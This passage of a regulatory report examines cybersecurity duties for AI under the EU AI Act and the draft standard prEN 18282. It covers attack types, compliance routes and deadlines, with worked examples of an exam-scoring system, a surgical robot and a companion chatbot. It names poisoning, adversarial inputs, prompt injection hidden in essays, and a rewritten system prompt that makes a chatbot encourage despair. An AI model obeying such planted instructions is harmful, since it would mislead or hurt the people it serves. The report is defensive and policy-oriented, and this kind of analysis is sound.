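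Compliance also costs more per car for models that sell in small numbers. If adapting an old model costs $1 million, that adds $500 to each car when the maker sells 2,000, but $2.50 when it sells 400,000. Hogg (2024) suggests in *Fortune* that the rules could help Chinese brands entering Europe. The five confirmed withdrawals came from Porsche and Audi, both part of the Volkswagen group, so they show a burden on low-volume models but not necessarily on small companies. The regulation also made allowances for older designs. For cars and lorries first approved before July 2024, a maker could show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity even if it had developed the vehicle before its management system existed.

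Monitoring duties add to the burden on small makers, because a company with 2,000 cars on the road needs people to watch for attacks, just as a large one does. Several small makers could share a monitoring service, which would also let them learn from attacks on each other's cars. Exempting small makers would be a poor alternative, because a collision caused by a false sign is just as dangerous in a rare car as in a common one.

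## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty and its draft standard

The EU AI Act sets one cybersecurity duty for AI systems in many fields, from exam marking to surgery, whereas UN Regulation 155 covers only vehicles and section 524B covers only medical devices. The duty applies only to systems the Act classes as "high-risk". The Act became law in August 2024, but no provider has to meet this duty before December 2027.

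### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, its measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks:

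| Kind of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false or malicious material in the training data |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model, that the developer builds on |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Gives the finished model an input designed to make it fail |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts secrets, such as private training data |
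| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model itself |

An attacker might slip essays with false marks into the training data of an exam-scoring system. The provider could prevent this by accepting essays only from known examiners, and detect it by having each new version of the system mark the same 500 essays as the last. If the marks shifted, the provider could respond by suspending automatic marking, then resolve the problem by removing the false essays and retraining the system. It could control the damage from anything it missed by having a teacher re-mark every essay close to the pass mark.

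It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders. The person who rewrote Grok's system prompt worked for xAI, and a provider could argue that an employee isn't a third party. The phrase also seems to exclude users who wear down a chatbot's safeguards, since they have permission to use the chatbot. Another paragraph of Article 15 partly covers both cases, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers don't separate attacks from other faults in this way. Their work on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them.

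Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity they have tested. It doesn't prescribe a measure, so one provider could publish an attack success rate and another only a general assurance.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can claim an exception if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but must write down its reasons before selling the system.

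AI can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law must require an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the first condition with household heating. AI that tunes the flame in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that schedules heating around a family's habits is not, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

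On that reasoning, the calendar attack on a home boiler would fall outside Article 15, as would many smart home appliances, according to the guidelines. But under the guidelines, psychological trauma counts as harm to health if it seriously interferes with everyday life, and failures caused by outside influences count if the danger is more than theoretical. The guidelines' example of an outside influence is data in an unexpected format, not an attack, so a provider that thinks only about accidents may decide that its system is harmless and never analyse what an intruder could do with it.

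The high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Lawmakers are to write matching requirements into the laws for those products, so UN Regulation 155 remains the main security check on a car. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into this group. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The duty would reach most household robots through these requirements. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, governments did not support a wider change that would have largely exempted medical devices and toys as well.

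### The new dates

An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), moved the deadline for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale by those dates stay exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design. A provider that lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling new copies of that model. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

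### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 sets a goal and leaves the engineering to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a draft, prEN 18282, in May 2026 at the Commission's request. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out a chain of steps, which a company might apply as follows to a surgical robot whose AI recognises blood vessels and keeps the blade away from them:

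1. *Circumstances.* The provider describes where the robot works and lists what needs protection, including the camera images and the model.
2. *Vulnerabilities.* The provider retrains the model on images from partner hospitals and can't check every label.
3. *Threats.* Someone with access to a partner's files could relabel vessels as harmless tissue.
4. *Risks.* The provider decides which of these dangers matter and which it will accept.
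5. *Measures.* It chooses controls, such as having two surgeons label each image independently.

For the last step, the draft has separate headings on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five kinds of attack, or 25 combinations in all. A provider working through them would quickly notice if it had good filters but no plan for handling a successful attack.

The draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the probability of an incident and the size of the loss. The FDA, by contrast, tells device makers not to estimate that probability from past data. A note to the definition describes the harm as "to an organization", a weakness similar to the one in ETSI's rule on corporate risk tolerance. The introduction does mention harm to people's health and safety, and providers are meant to feed the results into the wider risk management that the Act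 requires. Even so, a provider that followed the note literally could rate an attack by the company's own losses.

The testing clause is about four pages long. It covers tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, loss of confidentiality and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team tests and tests that combine several attacks. It also has headings on when to repeat tests, how much the attacker knows and what counts as a pass. Someone planning the home assistant tests described earlier would want nearly all of these.

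The pass mark has to depend on the circumstances. Suppose an exam board receives 100,000 essays, 0.5% of them contain hidden instructions to the scoring model, and the instructions work 3% of the time:

100,000 × 0.005 × 0.03 = 15 wrong marks

The board might catch most of these by having teachers re-mark a sample. For a surgical robot, an attack that worked 3% of the time would be unacceptable.

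The draft devotes about 11 pages to measures against the five kinds of attack, but only about one to generative AI, including large language models. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes material that a system retrieves while running. But testers have found prompt injection the hardest attack to stop, and one page leaves little room to cover designs such as CaMeL.

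The draft also leaves out conventional security, so it would not cover a missing permission check like the one on Bondu's staff console or in Unitree's cloud service. But under a recital of the Act published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also consider the underlying computer systems, so they need other standards to cover those.

If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative and justify it in its documents. This is sensible while the field is changing fast, but it makes the standard's strictness depend on whoever reads the justification, and for many systems that will be the provider's own staff.

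### Present status and criticism

The public enquiry in Lithuania ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282*. CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have announced the result. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before the first deadline.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, they skip the formal vote, publish the standard and deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any serious gap that a security expert spotted in June 2026 may remain until the second edition.

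Public criticism has so far focused more on how CEN and CENELEC write AI standards than on this draft's content. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because the standard will in practice set the level of security that counts as "appropriate", which Article 15 does not specify.

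### How a provider shows that it complies

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. The EU first cited a standard under the AI Act, the quality management standard EN 18286, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

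The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment for every listed use except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government, to examine its quality management and technical documents.

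AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a maker assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Makers of these products therefore can't use this option until the EU cites a standard or adopts a specification for security.

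The Cyber Resilience Act offers another way to comply for products that fall under both laws. A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity duty if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the second condition, a provider with strong passwords and signed updates but no defence against poisoned data shouldn't pass.

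A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Poisoned data could therefore enter through learning that the assessor has already accepted, as it could under the FDA's change control plans.

After sale, the provider has to monitor the system under a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Reports go to a national authority, or to the Commission's AI Office if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model. Reports on AI in regulated products and some other systems still go to national authorities.

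Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves actual harm, such as injury or a breach of fundamental rights. A flaw that a researcher finds before it causes harm doesn't qualify, and neither does an attack that hurts nobody. The Cyber Resilience Act partly fills this gap by requiring reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities even when nobody is injured.

### Three products compared

| | Exam-scoring system | Surgical robot | Companion chatbot |
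|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 15 apply? | Yes, as a listed use | Yes, as part of a medical device | Usually not |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body | None |

The exam-scoring system is high-risk because Annex III includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems are included because they can shape a person's career and ability to earn a living. If a student lost a university place because someone altered a mark, the harm could be serious, though it is unlikely to be physical.

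A small company might build the system on another company's language model and know little about the model's training data. The Act requires a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access that the small company needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, breaking this rule can lead to a fine.

The exemption for older models creates an odd difference between private and public users. A private school could buy a model first sold in November 2027 and use it indefinitely without Article 15 applying, but if a public authority used the same model to score exams, the system would have to comply by August 2030.

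For the surgical robot, the notified body that already reviews the device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation would also check the AI requirements. That regulation requires protection against unauthorised access but doesn't mention poisoned data or adversarial examples, which Article 15 covers. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, for those products. Exempting medical devices from the rules on poisoning would be hard to justify. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the robot's maker can't use the route it provides.

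The companion chatbot can do serious psychological harm, but it's neither a listed use nor, normally, a regulated product. A version that infers sadness from the user's voice or face would be high-risk under the Annex III entry on emotion recognition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Its provider would also need a notified body if there were no complete set of harmonised standards or common specifications. The entry doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

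Other parts of the Act do apply to the typed version. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the amendments left the existing bans in place, including one on certain manipulative AI. Providers must also make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. Neither rule requires the company to protect its system prompt from an intruder.

The Cyber Resilience Act will cover a companion app that people download, but probably not a companion available only through a website. Data protection law would require the website's operator to secure users' personal data, but a system prompt usually contains none. An intruder could rewrite the prompt so that the companion encourages despair, and neither Article 15 nor any product law would require the operator to prevent it.

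### Duties for the most capable models

Some of these products may run on a general-purpose model whose provider has separate duties. The Act sets extra rules for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments didn't postpone them.

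A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements. It treats security mainly as preventing model theft and unauthorized access. It also requires companies to say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking that the work is effective. At xAI, a clear owner for prompt changes might have noticed after the first incident that the review process was easy to skip.

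These duties protect the weights of the model behind a companion chatbot. They don't cover what a separate companion company adds, such as the system prompt, stored memories and user accounts. An attacker who wanted to hurt one user would usually find those easier to reach.

Enforcement has begun to affect the largest companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

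### Whether the delay was justified

The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities and assessment systems. Both reasons are fair. On the original date of 2 August 2026, the EU had cited no harmonised standards under the Act, and the enquiry on the security draft had closed less than three weeks earlier. Two honest providers could have interpreted "appropriate" very differently, and each might have paid for work that the final standard made useless. Patients could also have waited longer for a good surgical robot if too few notified bodies were ready to assess it.

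The strongest argument against the delay is that attacks will continue while the standard is unfinished. The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September 2026, just after the first rules would have taken effect. Uuk reports that in November civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. A duty can also work without a fixed standard, as section 524B does for American medical devices.

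The delay is easier to defend for the surgical robot than for the exam-scoring system. A notified body needs agreed criteria, or its decisions will vary from one robot to the next. The exam-scoring provider will assess itself with or without a standard, and it could have started with a threat analysis and a red-team test in August 2026.

The exemption for older models is harder to defend than either postponement. The postponements last 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, but a surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could stay on sale for a decade without meeting Article 15. Its maker would also have a reason to avoid any significant redesign, including one that made the robot more secure. The EU has already set a compliance deadline for older systems used by public authorities, and it could set one for every older system that can injure someone.
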